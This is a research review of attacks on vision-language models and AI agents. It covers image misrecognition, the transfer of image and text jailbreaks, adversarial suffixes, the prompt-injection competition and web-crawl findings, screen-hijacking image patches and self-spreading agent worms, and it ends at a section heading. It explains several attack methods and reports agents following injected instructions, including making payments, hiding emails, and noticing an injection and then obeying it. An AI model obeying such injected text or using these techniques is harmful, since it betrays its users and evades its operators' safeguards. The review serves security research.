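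Here too, the attack succeeds much less often with a smaller perturbation budget. The method by Shahgir and colleagues, using three encoders, had an average success rate of 69.0% on six open models at 16/255, but only 25.4% at 8/255. An attacker who needs a nearly invisible change is therefore much less likely to succeed than the headline figures suggest.

However, attacks are starting to take much less computation to produce in bulk. The small network, with no gradient steps afterwards, fooled the open models 53.4% of the time. MPCAttack fooled them 48.5% of the time and needed about 150 times as much computation. The network's success rate fell to 40.8% on kinds of objects that were not in its training data.

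Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simple transfer attacks work less well on commercial assistants than on open models, so it adds several surrogates and varied inputs when testing GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered up parts of each picture, asked an open model what it could see, and concentrated the perturbation on the regions that most affected the answers. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their highest success rates were 93% without querying the target and 97% when they probed the target itself, but typical rates may be much lower.

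### Images that are meant to make a model disobey

Image jailbreaks have a very different record. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They searched for a single image that would make a model answer many different harmful requests, adjusting the image to raise the probability of harmful answers prepared in advance. They could set every pixel to any value, so the image did not have to resemble an ordinary photograph. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored each reply on whether it was both harmful and useful to the person asking.

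The image always worked on the model it was optimised for, usually within 500 steps. It did not work on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the image gave the search too much freedom. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 adjustable values, enough for the search to jailbreak eight models separately without finding a weakness they share. A text jailbreak of 20 tokens gives the search far less room to do this.

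The altered images transferred to some extent, but only between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical parts and one had simply seen additional training data, the image raised the second model's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built for. Further training weakened the effect. After two more passes through the same data, a model scored about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored without any attack. Images built to attack eight close relatives of a target model worked almost perfectly on the target, except for one target that had gone through a separate first stage of training for the projector between its image encoder and its language model.

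These results cast doubt on some earlier claims of success. Niu and colleagues had reported transferable image jailbreaks, but they counted any reply that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues sent the prompt from that paper's showcase example to the same target model without any image and got almost the same answer. They do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

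*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* describes an image attack called UltraBreak. While searching for an effective image, it moves, rotates and resizes the image at random, discourages fine-grained noise, and rewards any reply with roughly the right meaning instead of one exact wording. One image built using only Qwen2-VL as a surrogate raised the average rate of harmful answers on five other open models from 6% to 52% on AdvBench, a standard set of requests.

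Part of that increase comes from UltraBreak's rewording of the request rather than from the image. In a test on four of those models, the new wording alone produced harmful answers about a quarter of the time, mostly from one weakly protected model, and adding the image raised the rate to 58%. The image clearly transfers between open models, but it contributes less than the main comparison suggests.

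The results on commercial models are weaker still. UltraBreak raised the rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude-3-haiku. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests, so each increase amounts to five to seven more answers. The researchers had removed the most harmful requests, and some of the increase may again come from the wording. The models were small and cheap, and already old by late 2026. UltraBreak makes progress on the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues described, but its success rates are far below those for misrecognition.

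### Seeing the wrong thing and breaking the rules

The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks have different aims. To make an assistant misread a picture, the attacker only has to change what the picture appears to show, and the assistant otherwise works normally. Separately trained encoders identify what a picture shows in fairly similar ways, since they all learned to distinguish objects such as dogs and buses. Zhang and colleagues saw a sign of this similarity when they started from random noise and aimed for the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image contained a recognisable figure and legible pieces of the words.

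A jailbreak image must also push a particular language model past its refusal training, and its effect must get through that model's own projector. Gupta and colleagues attributed the failures to the projector.

Weaker optimisation may also explain part of the gap, because Schaeffer and colleagues optimised for exact replies on complete models, while the misrecognition attacks matched embeddings and used random transformations. A fair comparison would pursue both aims on the same assistants with equally refined methods, which none of these studies did.

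An attacker can get around a rule that depends on recognising what is in a picture by causing the model to misrecognise it, without using a jailbreak. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request from Zhang and colleagues to create new images of ten public figures. After they altered the photographs so that their embeddings resembled those of computer-generated strangers, it accepted 86 of 100 requests, and most of the results in a sample still showed the real person. The part of the system that checked requests had apparently relied on the misleading embedding, while the part that generated the image copied the visible face.

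Nie and colleagues found the same weakness in content moderation. They asked two assistants to flag pictures showing violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking scenes. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unaltered pictures and 9.1% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The assistants also gave harmless descriptions of pictures they missed, in one case describing a decorated kitchen.

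## Do jailbreaks and injected instructions work across language models?

Many jailbreaks and injected instructions transfer between language models, mostly from well-defended models to weaker ones. Text that works on a weak model rarely gets past a strong one. These text attacks still transfer better than jailbreak images do. Attackers who can revise their text for each model succeed far more often than those who reuse it unchanged.

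### The suffixes of 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported the first automatic jailbreaks to transfer widely. The attack adds a suffix, a short and mostly meaningless string, to a harmful request. It finds the suffix with greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping search described earlier. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing to help, because a model that starts that way usually goes on to comply.

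The researchers optimised each suffix over 25 requests at once. They optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, and a third on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open model. They then tried 388 requests on five commercial models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
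| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Each in turn, until one works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

None of these models is current, but the results still show how widely vulnerability can vary. The strings that jailbroke GPT-3.5 on most requests had almost no effect on Claude 2. The bottom row makes the attack look more effective because it allows up to four tries per request. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight answers each time and counted the attack as a success if any was harmful.

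Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna, the surrogate, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Adding Guanaco as a surrogate raised the attack's success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but did not help on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes raised the rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer string and asked what the user meant. The suffixes also overfitted, as image attacks do. Transfer improved during the first half of the 500-step search and then declined, even though the suffix kept getting better on the surrogates.

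In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) report a faster way to find such suffixes, which also transfer between models. Their examples include GPT-3.5, which was the easiest target in 2023. Transfer to models with heavy safety training remained erratic, however, and for two years nobody could predict when it would happen.

### Why some pairs of models share jailbreaks

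Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict it. They took 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and drew ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. From the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ they computed two numbers:

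strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, …, s₁₀

Strength on the source model is how reliably a prompt works there. A prompt counted as breaking the target model if its success score reached 0.5, so one bad answer in ten was enough.

They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and then checked how far the two models' lists agreed:

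similarity = (neighbour pairs in both models) / (neighbour pairs in either model)

This measure doesn't depend on a model's internal coordinates, so two models can score as similar even when an attack on one model's internal numbers would fail on the other. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure also has little to do with how each model handles refusals.

Jailbreaks that were stronger on the source model were more likely to work on the target, and this relationship was stronger when the two models were similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, similarity predicted transfer noticeably better.

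The statistic behind these results is the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target scored higher on the source than one that failed. A high value means the source ranks jailbreaks in the right order for the target. It doesn't measure how many jailbreaks succeed, so a well-defended target could fall to very few prompts and still produce a high value.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more alike. They trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the source's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that the number of entries shared by the two models' lists of 100 neighbours rose from about 44 to about 59. Imitation within one family barely changed similarity, probably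 because those models already had so much in common.

Transfer rose in all three pairs, both for existing jailbreaks and for new suffixes optimised on the retrained source. This is much stronger evidence that similarity causes transfer than a correlation across ready-made models. But imitation also changes which jailbreaks are strong on the source, so part of the gain may come from better prompt selection. Similarity and transfer also did not rise in step during training. The paper attributes this to measuring similarity at only one layer.

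The distinction hardly matters to an attacker. The retrained model is a better surrogate, and the attacker can make it using only the target's answers to harmless questions. A company monitoring for jailbreak attempts would see none until the attacker sent the finished attack.

### What makes a suffix reusable

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 suffixes on each of four small or older open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't built for.

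Their explanation relies on a model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and its average state on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. If v is the refusal direction, a the internal state for the request alone and a′ the state once the suffix follows it, then

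push = a · v − a′ · v

measures how far the suffix moves the model away from refusing. Taken alone, one standard deviation of extra push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2, where the effect was weakest, and by about 35 on Llama 2, where it was strongest. Movement in other directions mattered less once push was taken into account. On Vicuna, the request itself mattered more than the suffix, because some harmful requests barely triggered refusal to begin with.

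A suffix's success on a new request depended little on how closely that request resembled the one for which the search had built the suffix. Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. Some suffixes even failed on their original request but worked on others. A good suffix therefore seems to weaken refusal in general, which is why it can work on requests it wasn't built for.

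Most of this evidence concerns universality, meaning reuse on the same model, rather than transfer between models. The researchers directly compared only one pair of models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Successes on Llama 3.2 were too rare to analyse.

Rewarding push during the search also made the suffixes modestly more effective. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but it fell below 1.4% when the reward was too large.

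Jailbreak prompts built on large models can also work on much smaller ones. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large models and ran them on six small ones, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the pattern of unsafe answers to harmful prompts was recognisably different from the pattern for harmless ones, so a defender could use small models as an early warning. The result is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses, since a model like OPT-125M never had safety training for a jailbreak to defeat.

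### Nonsense strings and ordinary language

The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) reports that jailbreaks asking the model to play a character transferred between models far more often than jailbreaks that hid the request in a cipher.

They argue that attacks in ordinary language work through meanings that all the models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. All these models learned from large amounts of human writing, so a role-play that makes one model treat a request as fiction will probably have the same effect on another. A meaningless suffix has no such shared interpretation, and different models may even split it into different tokens. Ciphers may also fail on a small model simply because it can't decode them, in which case a more capable model could be easier to fool.

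The nonsense suffixes from 2023 transferred even between models with different vocabularies, but ordinary language also helped. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

Injected instructions seem to follow the same pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared greedy coordinate gradient with a natural-language search in attacks on agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions for a user. It tested 80 combinations of user task and attack in banking, travel, office work and messaging. According to a summary by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, the natural-language search was better at finding injections that worked, and both success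 and transfer depended heavily on the model. Making an agent call the right tool with the right details requires more precision than getting a chatbot to begin its answer with "Sure", and a plain instruction can at least state those details.

### A public competition in hidden instructions

The largest body of evidence on injection across models comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Several companies whose models were tested also contributed authors to the paper.

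Each scenario gave the attacker control of one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In one, a user asks the agent for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it.

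Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke the Claude model in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and the Gemini model in all 37. The Claude and GPT families resisted attacks best. General ability predicted resistance poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Kimi K2. A developer can also improve its models' resistance quickly. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

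That selection contained 2,679 attacks, each of which had broken at least one model. The researchers ran them on every model in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus.

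Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions. That may be right, but selection alone would produce much of this pattern. Only strong attacks work on a hard target, and the people who broke Opus were probably among the most skilled. Participants could also carry an idea from one model to another, so some attacks were developed on more than one model. However, the rates understate the overlap, because many attacks failed on a second try even against the model they had originally broken.

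The most widely effective attack was a template that presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. Across 63 near-identical versions, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but these totals don't show that any single version worked on all nine models. Four of the five most successful templates each came from a single participant, which suggests that one person's idea can affect many products.

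The success rates for individual attempts are probably higher than real attackers would get, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most models also ran with reasoning turned off. Even so, developers have adopted the format for testing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists Gray Swan's injection arena and a public bug bounty among the outside evaluations of a new open model.

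### Reusing an injection or adapting it

Newer agents resist old injections well. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), researchers first tried ready-made injections on seven agents, then had an automated attacker revise each injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded for four of the agents. The last two columns separate attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to change something in an application.

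| Agent's model | Ready-made injection | After revision | Revised: change the answer | Revised: change an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |

The four models look about equally safe against the ready-made injections, with GPT-5.5 the safest. Revising the injections reveals a threefold difference between the best and worst models, and the gap is wider for attacks that change something in an application. A test that only replays known strings is therefore nearly useless for comparing vendors.

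The attacker eventually broke all seven agents on 284 tasks, or 27.7%. This shows that the agents tend to fail in the same situations, but not that a single text transfers between them, because the attacker revised the injection separately for each agent. If successes on different agents were independent, the attacker would have broken all seven on at most 13% of tasks, given the published rates. It broke Claude Sonnet 5 on about 314 tasks, and on nine-tenths of those it also broke every other agent.

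The success of attacks depended on the situation in other tests as well. In *INFUSE* (2026), injections compromised 19.6% of runs on average across model families, but 49.1% on one security-related task. Agents were evidently no more careful when their work concerned security. Salbego (2026) also used adaptive attacks in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, a study of 14 models that isolated one variable at a time.

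How well an adaptive attack works depends on the model that writes it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) had stronger and weaker models write injections and found that each stronger attacker lowered the defenders' resistance. The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. Keeping a database of strategies that had worked on earlier examples also helped with later ones, so the strategy behind an injection can carry over even when its wording does not. Results vary widely between tests. On 80 scenarios from an older benchmark, the adaptive attacker succeeded in only six within 25 queries, compared with two for an existing tool.

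Someone who plants an injection on a web page usually can't watch a stranger's agent read it and then revise the text, but they can test versions on their own account with the same product and publish one that works. This is a replication attack, so the high success rates of adaptive attacks are a better measure of the danger than the low rates for ready-made strings.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes to build

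The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with most of the leading developers, measures jailbreaks by how long its experts need to find one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the institute, Davies used "universal" for a jailbreak that reliably gets accurate, harmful help from one model over many requests. This is harder than getting a single forbidden answer, but the jailbreak doesn't have to work on a second model.

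The team had broken every model it tried, but one took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The team broke the first with an attack that was already public, so part of the increase may be the time needed to invent a new one. That would be expected if known jailbreaks are becoming harder to reuse. Davies calls working time a rough measure, and these times are for specialists with two years of practice.

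The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies as much by subject as it does between models. On one system, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful subjects took about ten minutes. Across different companies' latest models, the range was roughly 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress in defenses mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges, and only slightly to models' general ability. Those protections cover only the subjects a company has chosen to defend, and only while the model stays on the company's servers. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can remove its guardrails without a jailbreak.

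## How can web pages, emails and files carry an attack to many devices?

Some AI systems take in outside content by design, so an attacker can reach them without breaking into the device. A browser agent opens web pages, an email assistant reads incoming messages, and an agent that works from screenshots sees every picture on the screen. An attacker who puts a misleading input in a single page or post can reach many of the systems that read it. Sounds and road signs can also reach devices, through microphones and cameras.

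Some attacks on AI assistants require the attacker to have software running on the victim's device first. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the firm Manifold Security used a browser extension to forge a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This attack works only if the victim has already installed the extension.

### Content that devices fetch and content that people send

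An attacker who publishes content and waits for others to fetch it has little control over who does. Sending the content lets the attacker choose the victim, but it requires an address, or money for an advert, and the content has to get past a filter.

| Carrier | Whom the attacker must deceive or pay | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own web page | The search engine that ranks it | Most agents never visit; blocklists |
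| Comment or listing on another site | The site's moderators | Moderation, deletion, login walls |
| Shared document or wallpaper | Someone who opens or downloads it | Access permissions, file scanning |
| Email, message or calendar invitation | Often nobody, once it is delivered | Spam filters; the assistant may not read it |
| Advert | The advertising network, with money | Ad review, ad blockers |

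Search ranking matters most for a new page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In both, the attackers first manipulated search results to raise their pages' ranking, because an agent looking for software documentation will probably open one of the top few results.

Attacks by email depend less on chance than attacks through web pages. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations among the places where attackers hide instructions. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that the user may not have to do anything, because an assistant can draw on such material while working on something else.

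### How many devices does an attack reach?

The number of devices an attack affects is a product:

reach = devices in use × P(meets the input) × P(input arrives intact) × P(input misleads the model) × P(error has an effect)

Each probability applies only to the devices that remain after the previous step. Papers usually report the fourth factor because researchers can measure it in a laboratory.

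Suppose a million devices run agents and one in 1,000 opens the attacker's page. If the input survives intact on 80% of those 1,000 devices, 800 remain. An attack with a 90% laboratory success rate then misleads the agents on 720 of them. If a quarter of those errors lead to a harmful action, the attack affects 180 devices, or 0.018% of the million.

Raising the attack's success rate from 90% to 100% would compromise only 20 more devices, while getting the page in front of ten times as many agents would compromise 1,620 more. An attacker with a decent attack would therefore gain more by improving the page's search ranking than by refining the attack.

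The 90% figure also depends on every device running the model the attacker prepared for. If only one in ten does, and the attack doesn't transfer, it reaches 18 devices instead of 180. An attack that transfers would also reach some of the other 162.

Reach is an average, and the actual number of affected devices can be far above or below it because devices with the same model tend to fail on the same input. A single model update could therefore cut the number from 180 to almost none overnight.

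### Pictures that hijack a screen-reading agent

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that take screenshots of a computer and write commands to operate it. They altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, which was either part of a desktop wallpaper or the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. They used PGD to adjust the pixels until the agent's model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, was at least 99% likely to write each token of a short malicious program. One program filled the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website.

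The patch had to keep working after more changes than a picture sent straight to a chatbot would undergo. Two steps outside the attacker's control alter each screenshot: the agent shrinks it before the model sees it, and a separate program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements.

A patch built for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It worked 31% to 100% of the time with new requests on the same screen, depending on the setting and on how random the model's word choice was. It never worked on a new screen, even when only the positions of the desktop icons had changed.

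Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch over 12 requests and 12 screens together. On new requests and screens, the patches now worked every time with randomness turned off and 75% to 90% of the time at the highest randomness setting. Switching to a screen parser not used in the optimisation lowered the rate to between 24% and 98%.

In another test, the agent had to start from an empty desktop, find Bluesky and summarise the latest posts. Once it reached the site, patches on unfamiliar screens worked 38% to 67% of the time. At the highest randomness setting, though, the agent failed to reach the site in four out of five runs. Such failures give the agent's owner a little protection, because the agent may never encounter the patch.

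The attack's weak point was transfer to new models. One patch optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision hijacked each of them at least nine times in ten, but it failed on a fourth version that the researchers had left out of the optimisation. Jailbreak images have also transferred poorly to unfamiliar models.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that the danger remains serious because of scale. If such agents became as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. That rate is only an illustration. Their experiments measured what happens after an agent encounters the patch, usually as the first post in the feed, but not how often agents would encounter it. They suggest adverts and PDF files as further carriers, and adverts could be aimed at people likely to use agents.

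### From the model's words to a changed machine

An agent can write a malicious command without carrying it out, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *AgentHijack*. They put altered pictures on two kinds of technical web page they controlled and let agents visit the pages while doing harmless tasks. They ran 600 cases, covering every combination of 15 malicious goals, two pages, four harmless tasks and five models.

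The attack succeeded in 84.5% of cases, 47.0% or 20.3%, depending on what counts as success:

- In 507 cases (84.5%), the model's output contained the attacker's whole command.
- In 282 cases (47.0%), the agent's action parser, the program that turns the model's text into clicks and keystrokes, recognised the intended action.
- In 122 cases (20.3%), a check of the machine afterwards found the intended damage, such as a copied private key, a changed settings file or a stopped service.

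About half the attacks that survived each stage failed at the next. In one place the paper describes the 84.5% as an offline measure, so part of the first drop may come from moving the picture from stored screenshots to a live page, where cropping and compression alter it.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Command in the output | Action recognised | Machine changed |
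|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

The attack never changed UI-TARS's machine, even though the first column makes it look like the most vulnerable model. UI-TARS tended to click in the wrong place or repeat itself, while EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page without acting. More than half of the completed attacks were on Qwen3.5-4B. Some of this safety comes from clumsiness that developers are trying hard to remove, so more of these misreadings could cause damage as agents improve.

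Even the 20.3% figure comes from conditions that favored the attacker. Liu and colleagues built each picture on the same model they then attacked, so the test involved no transfer. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, which made a malicious command a smaller departure from the task. The picture also had to be in exactly the right place. In a separate check, it produced the command 11 times out of 12 at its original position and 0 times out of 96 when the researchers moved it. A different window size might therefore stop the attack.

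The 20.3% covers the last three factors of the reach formula under favourable conditions. The agents had already opened the page. If one agent in 1,000 opened it and one in ten of those ran the right model, the attack would damage about 20 machines per million agents.

### Injections on real websites

Plain text can carry an attack more flexibly than a picture that has to sit at one exact spot, and people already use it this way on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections. After checking the matches by hand, the team confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. The true number is higher, since the search would miss unusual wording and most other languages.

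Site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own pages, while 18% came from material such as job adverts and marketplace listings and 2% from comments and other user posts. Two further sources brought the collection to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce rubbish, and thousands were meant to stop AI systems from using the content or to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data. About 87% were invisible to a human visitor.

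Injections also persist on web pages, so a vulnerable agent can encounter one long after it was planted. Of the affected pages that an internet archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in the saved copy.

Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of these pages to 13 models and asked for summaries. Each model received every page in four formats, and the models followed the injected instruction in only 81 of the 5,200 runs. On plain text, small models complied 8% of the time, and the rate for all models was 3.9%. The overall rate was 1.1% on HTML, whose markup often reveals that a passage is hidden. Some of that apparent resistance came from models failing altogether on very long pages. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then obeyed it.

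The format also determines whether the input reaches the agent. About half the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page, so an agent that reads only the page's text never receives them.

As a very rough estimate, an agent that read random pages as plain text would follow an injection about once in three million pages. A million agents each reading 100 pages a day would together follow about 30 injections a day, mostly with silly results. Real agents don't browse at random, and injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but an attacker who manipulates search results can raise those odds.

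Google searched the same public web archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found mostly pranks, search promotion, experiments and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft it found were crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no totals and the archive leaves out most social media. The security company Forcepoint published evidence from live sites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

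A few of the attacks found look like serious crime. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The attacker hid the same message in many ways, presumably hoping that one would get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker. It rated severity by what attackers wanted, so an injection rated "critical" may never have hurt anyone.

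The Zscaler campaigns come closest to showing what could go wrong. One page was disguised as documentation for a Python library and contained instructions for coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. Zscaler tested the page in a sandbox, running its own agent with 26 models, and 4 of them made the payment. The other page impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. Mascellino reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated it as genuine only when they had no trusted copy of the real site to compare it with.

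These investigations prove that people are attempting such attacks. The successes they report come from the investigators' own tests, which don't show that any real user lost money or data. That is only weak reassurance, because a web crawl can find malicious content but can't detect whether it harmed anyone.

### Inputs that spread themselves

An input can spread to many systems if each system that reads it passes it on. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. In each chat, one agent picked a picture from its album and asked the other about it, and the other saved the picture in its own album. The researchers altered one picture so that agents would nearly always pick it, ask harmful questions and give harmful answers. They put it in one agent's album, and after 27 to 31 rounds almost all of the million agents were misbehaving.

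Their model of the spread resembles one for an infectious disease. If c is the share of agents carrying the picture, β (beta) the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ (gamma) the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · cₜ + β · cₜ · (1 − cₜ) / 2

The division by two is there because only half the agents ask questions in each round. The picture spreads if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. When it spreads, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% when β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. At the same β, raising γ to 0.4 by clearing albums more often would eventually eliminate the picture. A larger population offers little protection, since the researchers estimate that going from a million agents to a billion adds only about 14 rounds.

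All the agents ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so the picture never had to transfer to a different one. Using a mixture of models would reduce the misbehaviour but might not stop the spread. A separate search component, identical in every agent, chose the picture from the album, so an agent with a resistant model could still pass it on. If only a share s of the agents had a search component vulnerable to the picture, the picture would spread only when s · β was greater than 2γ. In the example with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, s would have to exceed 25%.

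Morris II, also from 2024, did something similar with email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes its message as having three parts: a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole message into the assistant's output, and a harmful task such as adding private details to a reply. An assistant that stores incoming mail and looks it up when drafting replies can later retrieve the message and send it on. The researchers tested this with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are a standard research dataset. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant.

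At that rate, an infected assistant would have to send more than five messages to similar assistants for the infection to grow. The attack is called "zero-click" because the recipient doesn't have to open anything, but the assistant still has to store, retrieve and process the message. Morris II ran in a controlled setting and never spread over public email.

Later designs depend less on a model's ability to copy text. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the message gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, which the agent loads and trusts at the start of every session. The agent then passes the attack to others in its replies. Two versions travel as a web page or an add-on package, so each new victim gets an almost exact copy however long the chain. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that uses files to move between different agent products without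 human action. Both are research demonstrations, but they cast doubt on the idea that a mix of products is enough to stop a worm. Ordinary instructions in a file can work on several products, whereas the Agent Smith picture was tuned to one model.

### When the agent does the breaking in

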